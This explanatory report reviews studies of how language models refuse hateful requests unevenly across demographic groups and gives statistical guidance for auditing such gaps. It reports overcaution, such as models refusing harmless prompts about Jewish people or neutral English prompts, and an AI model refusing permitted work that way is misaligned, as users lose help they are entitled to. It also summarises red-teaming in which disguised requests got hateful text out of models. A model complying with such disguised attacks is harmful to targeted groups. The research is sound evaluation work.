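Khorramrouz and Levy took 800 harmful requests, mostly short ones from an existing safety dataset, and replaced the target group in each with a blank. One was a request for a news report blaming the group for global conflicts. They filled the blanks with 41 groups and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

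| Trait | Most refusals | Fewest refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexican | American, Canadian, French |
| Religion | Jewish, Muslim | Taoist |
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women |
| Sexual orientation | Varied by model | Heterosexual |

The three models mostly agreed on these groups but differed on others. GPT-4o also refused many requests about Chinese people and Iranians, while Llama refused many about Ethiopians and Congolese people.

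GPT-4o was the only model with no statistically significant difference between genders. An auditor can measure the size of such differences by converting the study's test results to Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no link between the group and the type of reply) to 1 (a complete link). For gender, Cramér's V is about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for Llama. For religion, it is 0.20 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for Llama. A model can therefore treat genders almost alike and religions quite differently, so an auditor has to test each trait separately.

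The refusal counts are more trustworthy than the rest of the grading. Software classified about 72% of the replies by matching standard refusal phrases, and each model graded the rest of its own replies. Measured against human grading, this method scored 98 out of 100 at identifying full refusals but only about 55 at identifying compliance or partial refusal. Confusing those two matters less here, because a partial refusal still supplies the harmful text.

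Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure how harmful the replies were. The same request may produce a milder list of stereotypes about Taoists than about Mexicans, so equal refusal rates would not necessarily mean equal harm.

### Combined identities and unlisted traits

Under Facebook's subset rule, adding an unlisted trait to a protected group removed its protection. To see how models handle combinations, Khorramrouz and Levy paired nationalities and religions with genders to make 24 combined groups, and tested each with 400 of the requests. The results for GPT-4o and Llama depended on the combination.

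- **Two groups with high refusal rates**, such as Mexican transgender men, usually had a combined rate between the two separate ones.
- **Two groups with low refusal rates** had a combined rate close to the lower one if the pair included men, and close to the higher one if it included women.
- **One of each**, such as American transgender women, usually had a rate similar to that of the more protected group. In GPT-4o, some of these combinations had higher refusal rates than transgender people in general.

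This looks more like an "or" rule than Facebook's "and" rule, since one well-protected trait was usually enough. But the traits tested were nationality, religion and gender, which all appear on typical lists of protected characteristics. Facebook's rule failed on groups that combined a listed trait with an unlisted one, such as black children and female drivers, and the test included no such groups.

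There is some evidence on unlisted traits by themselves. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models for jokes that one kind of person might tell about another, then swapped the teller and the target. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the models refused when the more socially advantaged person told the joke.

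| Joke teller and target | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about a poor one | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Skinny person about a fat one | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Software engineer about a janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |
| White person about a Black one | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |

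Meta's hateful conduct policy does not list wealth or body size as protected traits, and it protects occupation only alongside a listed trait. But four of the models protected poor people, fat people and janitors much more than their counterparts. Grok 4 had a large gap only for race.

These figures probably overstate the typical gap, because Kim and colleagues selected the pair with the largest differences in each category. The swap also changes both the joke teller and the target, and the teller alone affects refusals. Models refused about 15 percentage points less often when the request named a blind person or a janitor as the teller than when it named no teller.

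### Disguised requests about minority groups

Brito and colleagues made their requests harder to recognise by placing hateful content inside elaborate stories and arguments. They wrote 43,961 prompts about 16 minority groups, covering 13 groups in English and nine in Portuguese, and tested 14 models. Most were open models, which anyone can download, but they also tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three models judged the replies, including one of the 14 tested. Their majority verdict matched human graders about 90% of the time.

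Within a single model, defence rates differed between groups by as much as 42 percentage points. The table shows the average difference from the overall defence rate, in percentage points, for groups tested in both languages.

| Group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jewish people | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
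| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

Of the groups shown, Black people had the best protection in both languages and disabled people had the worst. In English, the models protected Mexican people well and Chinese people badly, although both are frequent targets of xenophobia. The Portuguese prompts also covered old people, whom the models protected poorly.

However, Brito and colleagues built each prompt from a prejudiced sentence in an existing collection, and the sentences were not matched across groups. One attack on Asian people started from the claim that they are usually short. If the sentences about disabled people were less obviously hateful than those about Black people, a model could refuse fewer of the requests about disabled people without treating the groups differently.

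The researchers resampled their prompts 1,000 times and got a stable pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but resampling doesn't address this problem. The Portuguese results are more reassuring because they came from a separate collection of sentences written for that language, and Black people still ranked near the top and disabled people near the bottom.

### Refusing more does not mean protecting more

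Neither study included harmless requests, so neither could measure over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas measured both over-refusal and harmful compliance in more than seven million replies from 21 open models. The correlation between the two across the models was −0.032, or practically zero.

In one test, Airavata, a model developed for India, refused 41% of harmless prompts and still complied with 12% of harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B had rates below 1% for both. Some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so an auditor can't infer one error rate from the other. A developer adjusting a particular model may still have to accept more of one error to reduce the other.

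Most models had very small gaps between groups in harmful compliance. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 0.20% of hateful prompts about women and 0.04% of those about Muslims. The first rate is five times the second, but the difference is only 16 harmful replies per 10,000 prompts. Airavata had the highest rate for any group, giving harmful replies to 8.99% of prompts about mental disability.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models generally protect disabled people badly. Their figures show this much more clearly for Airavata than for better-known models. Llama 3.1 8B had its highest rate for women, and DeepSeek-R1 7B for Jewish people.

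Over-refusal varied more between groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the same collection, but 11.5% of those about Latino people and 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Its rate of harmful compliance for Jewish people was 0.19%, the second highest among the groups the researchers singled out. The model was unusually likely to refuse harmless messages about Jewish people, but it was not unusually good at refusing attacks on them. Facebook similarly left up abuse of Black users while deleting their posts about racism. Llama 3 8B, the model's predecessor, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

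Some newer models still have this problem. According to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English, including 17.8% of the English prompts that used the phrase "Black person", but none in Swahili. Gemini refused none in either language.

Many bias tests miss these refusals because researchers discard them before scoring the replies. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked models about ordinary situations, such as renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none of the prompts.

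Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and scored all the replies with seven bias-measuring tools. None of the tools detected the gap. Those that could tell biased replies from unbiased ones usually scored a polite refusal as unbiased, so including the refusals made the model's treatment of North Koreans look fairer. Each tool scored one reply at a time, and a single refusal can't show that the model refuses more often for one group than for another, so an auditor has to count refusals separately for each group.

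### Why one study finds a gap of 42 points and another less than one

Brito and colleagues took the sentences behind all their English prompts from a collection called ToxiGen, and Al Hasan and Biswas used the same collection for their comparison of groups. The two teams differed mainly in what they asked the models to do with those sentences.

Many of Al Hasan and Biswas's prompts were statements, which a model could answer safely by disagreeing. All but three of their models gave harmful replies to fewer than 1% of the hateful prompts from ToxiGen. Brito and colleagues turned the sentences into explicit demands for hateful text and disguised them. GPT-4o mini complied with 72% of these demands and Qwen 3 32B with 84%. Average defence rates in English ranged from about 7% against the most effective type of disguise to 39% against the least effective.

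A test that is too easy can completely hide a gap between groups. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused every plain request for hate speech, so a test using only those requests would have found no gap in either model. When the requests were less direct, their refusal rates fell to 88% and 80%, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 96% to 30%.

The choice of grader can also change the result. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models grade the same replies from Llama 3.1 8B. The rate of harmful compliance was 0.11% under one grader and 1.12% under the other. This tenfold difference is larger than the fivefold difference between women and Muslims. The two models' grades differed mostly on replies that gave indirect help or added a warning.

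The grader may also detect harm less reliably for some groups. Wang and Song found that one model missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups. If that model were the grader, it could overlook harmful replies about women and make the trained model seem to protect them better than it does.

The small and large gaps may both be accurate, but for different users. Someone who types a crude request into a well-trained chatbot will probably get a refusal, whichever group it concerns. A harasser willing to rephrase the request can find much larger differences between groups. The harasser is also more likely to publish the output, so an auditor should report results for rephrased requests as well as crude ones.

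### Does scale widen the gaps?

Brito and colleagues argue that larger models protect groups less evenly. In their clearest example, Qwen 3, the average defence rate rose from 2% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version to 16% in the 32-billion-parameter version, but the standard deviation between groups also rose, from 0.004 to 0.062.

The spread between groups is fifteen times larger in the larger model, but the smaller model refused almost nothing, so its groups had little room to differ. Dividing the spread by the average gives 0.20 for the smaller model and 0.39 for the larger one, so by this measure unevenness roughly doubled.

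Another approach is to compare the spread with the largest one possible. If the average defence rate is m, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.14 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one. The actual spread was about 3% of this maximum for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one. The gap widened, but how much it widened depends heavily on the measure.

The smaller model's defence rate was close to 2% for every group. In the larger model, it was 31% for Black people, 8% for physically disabled people and 7% for people with mental disabilities. The gap between groups widened without any group losing protection, because the rate rose by about 29 percentage points for Black people and about five or six for disabled people.

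Gemma 3 followed a similar pattern, with the spread rising from 0.025 in its smallest version to nearly 0.095 in its largest. But Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study, had an average defence rate of 36%, higher than GPT-4o mini's 28%. Its spread was about 0.059, or 16% of its average. A small model can thus be safer than a large one and protect groups more evenly, which suggests that training matters more than size. The comparison within the Llama family is imperfect because the different sizes came from different releases.

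The trend cannot continue indefinitely. If a model refused 99% of harmful requests spread equally across 13 groups, its defence rate for any one group would be at least 87%, even if all its failures concerned that group. Gaps between groups should therefore shrink as a model approaches complete refusal. The models in this study were far from that point, so their results provide little evidence about a model that refuses almost everything.

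### Training that helped a group it left out

Brito and colleagues also tried to repair Llama 3.2 1B with direct preference optimisation. For each harmful request, they used a refusal from Gemini as the preferred reply and the model's own harmful reply as the rejected one. They left out every example about Native Americans, then tested the model on roughly 2,000 prompts about that group. The defence rate rose from 0.32 to 0.73, which is good evidence that a developer does not need separate examples for every group.

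It is less clear what the model learned, because every preferred reply was a refusal and the Native American prompts used the same kinds of disguise as the training prompts. The model could have learned to recognise attacks on people in general, or to refuse long, strange requests that mention a minority. Harmless requests in the same style would distinguish these explanations, but the researchers had none, so they could not check for over-refusal.

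Another experiment left one type of disguise, instead of a group, out of the training examples. The defence rate on that type rose from 0.06 to 0.39, so the model had evidently learned something beyond the disguises it was trained on, though it still complied with most of these requests.

The experiment also does not show whether the training narrowed the gaps between groups. If Black people's defence rate rose by as much as Native Americans', the difference between them would remain. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) proposes training models directly so that each kind of behaviour, such as refusing, is equally likely when only the demographic wording of a prompt changes. It argues that standard reward training does not enforce this. A developer would still need to check the level of protection, since a model can treat groups equally while protecting all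 of them poorly.

### Refusals that depend on who is asking

A model can also treat its users unevenly. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, most of them after a short introduction describing the user. When users asked for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests, the model refused younger, female and Asian-American users more often.

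It also tended to refuse political requests that clashed with the user's views. When asked for conservative arguments, it refused liberals 76% of the time and conservatives 44% of the time. When asked for liberal arguments, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40% of the time. Even the American football team a user supported made a difference, and it refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often for every type of request.

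ChatGPT wrote the introductions, and their wording may explain some of these results. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of introductions for users of the same race, refusals of requests for restricted information differed significantly between the sets. The differences by age and gender are therefore less certain than the political differences, which did not have this problem.

GPT-3.5 is now mainly of historical interest, but newer models can also treat users differently. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of users and asked them to rate their agreement with political survey questions. The table shows how often each model refused on the first attempt.

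| Model | All users | Liberal users | Politically neutral users | Conservative users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |

GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the time, and its refusal rate varied by no more than five percentage points for any user trait. The models differed in which racial group they refused most. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users most (43%), while Llama 4 Scout (12%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (22%) refused white users most.

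A developer might reasonably want its model not to express political opinions, so these refusals are not necessarily over-refusals. But that policy doesn't justify answering a liberal and refusing a conservative who asks the same question.

Users also reveal their identity through how they write. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete sentences based on Wikipedia. The models refused more often when a user stated that he was Black, but almost never when the instructions imitated African American English. The dialect prompts also produced more negative replies on sensitive subjects, particularly politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models react to explicit identity words, which would fit the pattern in automated filters. But they wrote the dialect prompts with a language model's help, so real speakers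 might get different results.

### Prominent groups, not majorities

Facebook's 2017 rule protected white men but not black children, and its software was best at removing mild insults against white people and men. The language models in these tests have nearly the opposite bias, refusing more requests about Black, Jewish, Muslim and transgender people than about men, Americans or heterosexuals.

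Models do not protect all minorities equally. Brito and colleagues suggest that models better protect the groups most prominent in American public debate, because English training data contains so much discussion of them. This would explain why Black people are better protected than disabled people, and why the order is the same in Portuguese. It doesn't explain why Llama refused so many requests about Congolese people, or why GPT-4o refused so many about Chinese people. None of the three main studies examined the models' safety training data, so the explanation remains a guess.

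Kim and colleagues' results suggest that how vulnerable a group seems also affects how well models protect it. The models in their study refused far more jokes by able-bodied people about physically disabled people than the reverse. Brito and colleagues found weak protection for disabled people, but their test included no majority groups, so the two results are compatible. A model could protect disabled people better than able-bodied people but worse than Black people. No study here measured protection for all three groups with the same requests.

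Women don't fit any simple account of uneven protection. Khorramrouz and Levy found that women had nearly as little protection as men, and in Brito and colleagues' English test their protection was below the average for minority groups. Sex is on Meta's list of protected characteristics and sexism gets plenty of public attention, but neither seems to have been enough to give women strong protection.

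The first prediction was that unlisted groups and combinations would get less protection. For these models, being on the usual lists is a poor predictor of how well a group is protected. Disabled people were often badly protected even though disability is on Meta's list, and poor people were better protected than wealthy people despite being unlisted. Old people in the Portuguese test did fit the prediction. Combinations of listed traits mostly kept their protection, but combinations that include an unlisted trait still need testing.

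Whether a gap between groups is unfair depends partly on the auditor's standard. An auditor who thinks protection should be proportional to harm might accept a model that refuses to insult Americans less often than it refuses to insult Mexicans. The same standard does not justify protecting disabled people less than other vulnerable groups, unless the developer can show that attacks on them do less harm.

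### Retesting current models

The three main studies used models from 2025 or earlier, many of them small. None of the studies of attacks on groups covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are recent, but Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested how they treat users, which doesn't show how they treat the targets of hateful requests. An auditor should use the older results to decide which groups to examine, but should not assume the gaps are still the same size.

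The test should include majority groups, minorities, unlisted groups and combinations such as black children. For each group, the auditor needs plain harmful requests, harder versions of the same requests, and harmless requests that mention the group. Within each set, only the name of the group should change. Some attacks, including many stereotypes, make sense for only one group, and the auditor should report these separately.

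Evaluators need to test more than one group to find out whether a model protects some groups better than others. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gave Google's Gemma 3 a guardrail score of 57 out of 100, the lowest among the open models it tested. That result can help someone choose a model with better protection for Jewish people, but it doesn't show whether Gemma 3 protects them better or worse than it protects Muslims.

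For harmless requests, *SCOPE* (2026) offers 120,640 matched pairs of prompts about 1,536 demographic groups. They include questions and requests for recommendations, which are closer to everyday use than requests for insults. An auditor would still have to check that each pair is harmless and makes sense for both groups. Difficult examples matter here too, because *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models score close to the maximum on older tests of over-refusal.

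The same study shows why the auditor should record whether each refusal came from the model or from a filter. Across 7,664 prompts, a filter stopped Claude Opus 5 from answering 794 times, and the model itself refused 790 times. The filter stopped 517 prompts that their sources had labelled harmless. If such refusals fell mostly on one group, retraining the model would leave about half of the problem in place, because the filter would stay the same.

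The auditor should sort replies into full refusals, partial refusals, compliance and misunderstandings. Partial refusals that supply the harmful text count as harmful compliance. At least two graders should judge the replies, and if they are models, they should come from different developers. Where the text allows it, the auditor should hide from the graders which group the request named. People should then check a sample of replies for every group, including some on which the graders agreed.

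## Choosing the sample and reading the numbers

*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes an audit of a moderation system that wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless items in no identifiable language (16.7%) and 4 of 46 in English (8.7%). One more error in the smaller group would have roughly doubled the 8-point gap. In a simulation, the chance of detecting a real gap of this size was about 11%, so it was sensible that the audit did not count the gap as real.

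An auditor can avoid this problem by working out the sample size before sending any prompts. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model refuses attacks on group A more often than attacks on group B. The true rates, which the auditor doesn't know, are 90% and 85%.

### How many prompts

The auditor first decides how often the test may be wrong. A common choice is 5% significance, so that a model with no gap appears to have one 5% of the time, and 80% power, so that the test detects a real gap of the chosen size 80% of the time. If the auditor writes separate prompts for each group, the number needed per group is

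n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / d²

Here p_A and p_B are the refusal rates and d is the gap between them. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual replies vary. With the unrounded values of 1.96 and 0.84, the first part of the formula is 7.85. The rest is (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05², or 87, so the auditor needs 7.85 × 87, or 683 prompts per group.

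With only 100 prompts per group, the auditor would detect this gap about 19% of the time, so finding no gap would be weak evidence of even protection. Smaller gaps require many more prompts, about 2,500 per group if the rates were 90% and 87.5%. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance how small a gap the audit should be able to detect.

### Why matched prompts need fewer

Some requests are easier to refuse than others, whichever group they name. If the requests differ between groups, that variation adds noise to the comparison. Matched prompts remove much of this noise because they change only the group named. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this argument for comparing two models on the same questions, and the algebra also works for comparing two groups on one model.

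Suppose the model refuses 82% of the requests for both groups, 8% only when they name A, and 3% only when they name B. It refuses the remaining 7% for neither. The gap is 8 − 3 = 5 points, and the number of pairs needed is

n = 7.85 × (0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05²) / 0.05² = 338

The auditor now needs 676 prompts in total instead of 1,366. The saving depends on how often the model gives both versions the same answer. If its two decisions were unrelated, it would refuse 13.5% of requests only for A and 8.5% only for B, and the auditor would need 683 pairs, which is 1,366 prompts again. A small pilot test gives a rough estimate of how often the answers match.

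The auditor runs the 338 pairs and gets these results.

| | Refused for B | Not refused for B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused for A | 277 | 27 |
| Not refused for A | 10 | 24 |

The model refused 304 attacks on A (89.9%) and 287 on B (84.9%). The gap is 5.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 8.5. This is good evidence of a gap, but its size is still uncertain, so the auditor should report the whole interval.

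### When swapping the name changes the meaning

A matched pair is a fair comparison only if both versions ask for the same thing. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) calls pairs such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" asymmetric counterfactuals. People often use the first sentence as an insult, so a filter should not have to score the two equally.

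They concentrated on harmless comments because they expected fewer of these pairs there. An attack may depend on a stereotype about one group, so replacing the group's name can remove the harm, whereas a harmless comment seldom becomes an attack when the name changes. An auditor who wants to know how a model handles attacks needs harmful templates and has to check them more carefully.

*Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of how models interpret pronouns, rejects a swap if it contradicts common knowledge or changes the meaning. Some words have no plausible substitute, such as "transition" in text about transgender people, an example from *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022). Khorramrouz and Levy favoured short prompts because longer ones tended to contain details specific to one group, and then selected generic prompts by hand.

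Swapping one group for another can change how harmful a request is, even when the new request makes sense. A request for an article claiming that a group secretly controls the banks repeats an old conspiracy theory if the group is Jewish people, but is merely strange if it is Taoists. A model that refuses only the first may be responding to a real difference in harm. People who know each group should therefore read every completed template, without seeing the model's replies, and judge whether it makes sense and how harmful it is. Templates whose ratings differ greatly between groups belong in a separate set.

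The auditor should expect to lose some templates this way. Wang and Song report that only 421 of the 553 HateCheck templates that name a target exist in identical form for all seven groups. At that rate, an auditor who needs 338 usable templates should write about 450.

The choice of name for each group also needs a check. Khorramrouz and Levy replaced "Jews" with "Jewish people" and found no significant difference. An auditor can test two names for every group and compare the results as if the names referred to different groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar control that compares two samples from one model, where any difference must be noise. If two names for group A produce a 4-point gap, a 5-point gap between A and B is not convincing evidence of a difference between the groups.

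### Rewordings and repeated runs

Writing 34 requests and rewording each one about ten times would provide much less information than writing 338 different requests. If the model refuses a request, it will probably refuse most rewordings of it too.

In Miller's example, a reading test has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent made the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, about a third of its correct value. An auditor who rewords requests should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole requests, each with all its versions, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does.

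A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Depending on the model, the grader's verdict changed between runs for 18–28% of the prompts. Even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness, it changed for 5–12%, partly because the grader was inconsistent. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so these figures may overstate the problem for hateful requests.

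Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at zero temperature, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the behaviour being tested. An auditor should use the temperature that the product's users get.

Repeating runs reduces the number of pairs needed, but it can cost more in grading. Suppose half of the variance in the differences between A and B comes from the model answering the same prompt differently from run to run. Averaging three runs would cut the number of pairs needed from 338 to 225 but raise the number of replies to grade from 676 to 1,350. That is worthwhile if good templates are hard to write and replies are cheap to grade.

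An average over runs also understates what a persistent user can get. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success against A and 15% against B, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once against A and an 80% chance against B, so the gap grows from 5 points to 15. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, retrying makes no difference.

### Comparing sixteen groups

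An auditor with 16 groups can compare 120 pairs. If the model treated every group identically, about six of those comparisons would still look significant at the 5% level by chance.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.04% for each one. In the sample-size formula, 1.96 becomes 3.53, and the number of separate prompts needed rises from 683 to about 1,660 per group. With matched prompts and the same pattern of refusals as before, about 820 templates would be enough.

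The correction would change the conclusion about A and B. If the model had no real gap between them, a difference at least as large as the one in the 338 pairs would occur about 0.5% of the time. That is convincing if the auditor set out to compare those two groups, but not if the auditor singled them out as the most striking of 120 pairs of groups.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compared four language models' answers on 18 exam subjects under personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant type. Of 720 comparisons, five were statistically significant before correction and two afterwards. An auditor who published only the first five would have badly misled readers.

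An auditor can save prompts by choosing a few comparisons in advance. Five comparisons would need about 1,020 separate prompts per group. The auditor could base the comparisons on gaps in the written rules, for example by comparing a group that the rules leave out with a similar group that they name.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two corrections that are less strict than Bonferroni. Holm's method tests the most significant of the 120 results against 5% divided by 120, the next against 5% divided by 119, and so on, stopping at the first result that misses its threshold. It gives the same protection against false alarms and never finds fewer gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps, which suits a first search for groups to examine more closely.

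Anything found in such a search needs a second test on new prompts. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) shuffled the errors in an existing test so that any pattern in them was false. In one setting, its search found a pattern in 22.6% of trials, but a check on held-out data confirmed a pattern in only 8.4%. With small samples, however, the method also rarely confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 points.

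### When the grader makes mistakes

These calculations assume that every reply is graded correctly, but a judge model will make mistakes. The table shows what happens when a judge correctly recognises 90% of non-refusals but its accuracy on refusals varies.

| Refusals the judge recognises | True refusal rates (A, B) | Measured refusal rates (A, B) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for both groups | 90%, 85% | 82%, 78% | 4 points |
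| 95% for A, 90% for B | 90%, 90% | 86.5%, 82% | 4.5 points |

In the first row, the measured rate for A is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82%. Errors pull both rates towards 50%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4. With a smaller gap and more variable results, the auditor needs about 1,570 separate prompts per group instead of 683.

The second row is worse because the judge has created a gap where none exists. Adding more prompts would only make this false gap look more certain.

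An auditor can correct for these errors by having people grade a sample of the replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older formula from disease testing:

true rate = (measured rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Here s is the share of refusals that the judge labels correctly, and t is the share of other replies that it labels correctly. In the first row, A's corrected rate is (0.82 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 90%, which matches its true rate.

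The auditor has to estimate s and t separately for each group. In the second row, pooling the groups would give an s of 92.5% and corrected rates of 92.7% and 87.3%, widening the false gap from 4.5 points to about 5.5. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse error when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. The judges were much better at grading one model's answers than the other's, and applying the same correction to both gave high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

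Correcting each group's results separately takes a lot of human grading. Suppose the auditor uses the 90% judge on 1,570 prompts per group and has people check a random 400 replies from each group. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of about 6.3 points either way on the corrected gap. If the auditor used only the 400 human grades per group, the margin would be about 4.6 points.

The judge adds so little because 90% of the replies about A are refusals, so someone who labelled every reply "refusal" without reading it would also be right 90% of the time. A judge that was right 98% of the time would cut the margin to about 3.2 points, so an auditor should measure a judge's accuracy before relying on it.

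Adding more judges may not help much. In Brito and colleagues' study, the majority verdict of three judge models matched human graders 90.5% of the time, no more often than the best of the three did alone. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the majority would have matched the graders about 97% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also concludes that majority voting does not reliably improve judge models, and that mixing model families does not by itself make their errors independent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges disagree more on some safety criteria than on others, so good agreement on one criterion does not guarantee it on another.

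Brito and colleagues' human graders checked 2,112 replies, or 96 per group in each language. That is plenty for estimating overall accuracy. But for a single group, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way, which is too wide to rule out the difference between 95% and 90% that created the false gap.

### When one group's prompts are more toxic

Many existing test collections contain a different mix of toxic and harmless prompts for each group. Suppose 80% of the prompts about group A are toxic, compared with 20% of those about group B, and the model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones regardless of group.

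- For A, it refuses 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 10% = 74%.
- For B, it refuses 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%.

The 48-point gap comes entirely from the choice of prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas adjust for this by calculating each group's refusal rates separately for toxic and harmless prompts, then averaging the two with the same weights for every group. If A and B have the same number of prompts, half of the whole collection is toxic, so both groups have an adjusted rate of 0.50 × 90% + 0.50 × 10% = 50%. In their data the adjustment was much smaller, at most 1.2 points for Llama 3 8B and 2.2 points for Teuken, a European model.

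The adjustment can't correct for differences within the toxic prompts, such as blatant attacks on A and subtle ones on B. An adjusted rate of 50% could also come from a model that refuses half of the toxic prompts and half of the harmless ones, which would be a terrible result. An auditor should therefore publish a model's refusal rates for toxic and harmless prompts separately.

An auditor who uses matched prompts doesn't need the adjustment, because every group gets the same mix. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, GLM-5.3-Flash's excess of wrongly flagged statements about Black people shrank to 3.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8).

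Matched harmless prompts also help explain a gap in refusals of attacks. Suppose the model refuses 12% of harmless prompts about A and 7% of those about B. This 5-point gap is as large as the gap for attacks, so the model may be more likely to refuse any prompt that mentions A. If it refuses harmless prompts about both groups equally often, a more likely explanation is that it recognizes attacks on A better. About 540 separate harmless prompts per group would be enough to detect the difference between 12% and 7%.

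### Rare failures

A well-trained model may refuse every plain request in a test. If it fails on 1% of such requests, its chance of refusing 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A model with a perfect score on 300 prompts could therefore still have a failure rate of nearly 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

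If the model passes all 300 prompts for each of the 16 groups, the auditor can report that each failure rate is probably below 1%, but not that the rates are equal. The model might fail on 0.9% of attacks on one group and 0.09% of attacks on another. Detecting a gap as small as the one between women and Muslims in Al Hasan and Biswas's results for Llama 3.1 8B would take more than 7,000 separate prompts per group. Using harder requests, which produce more failures, usually reduces the number of prompts needed to detect a gap.

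Grader errors matter more when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful will report about three failures in 300 replies from a model that never fails. People should read every reply the grader marks as harmful, and a random sample of the rest to look for missed failures. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a failure rate exceeds a fixed limit when the grader is imperfect. An auditor could set one limit for all groups, which would be more practical than ranking tiny failure rates.

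### Largest gap, worst group or spread

Three measures can summarize the results for 16 groups. The largest gap is the difference in refusal rate between the best- and worst-protected groups. The second measure is the refusal rate for the worst-protected group alone. The spread, usually the standard deviation, measures how far the groups typically are from their average. These invented models show how the three measures can lead to different conclusions.

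| Refusals of harmful requests | Largest gap | Worst group | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 15 groups, 60% for one | 30 points | 60% | 7.5 points |
| 90% for eight groups, 75.5% for eight | 14.5 points | 75.5% | 7.5 points |
| 60% for all 16 groups | 0 points | 60% | 0 points |

The spread can't distinguish the first model from the second, although the first protects one group far less than the others. The largest gap and the spread both make the third model look perfect, although it protects no group better than the first model protects its worst-protected group. For an auditor concerned with protection, the worst group's rate is the best headline figure, because a developer can't improve it by protecting other groups less.

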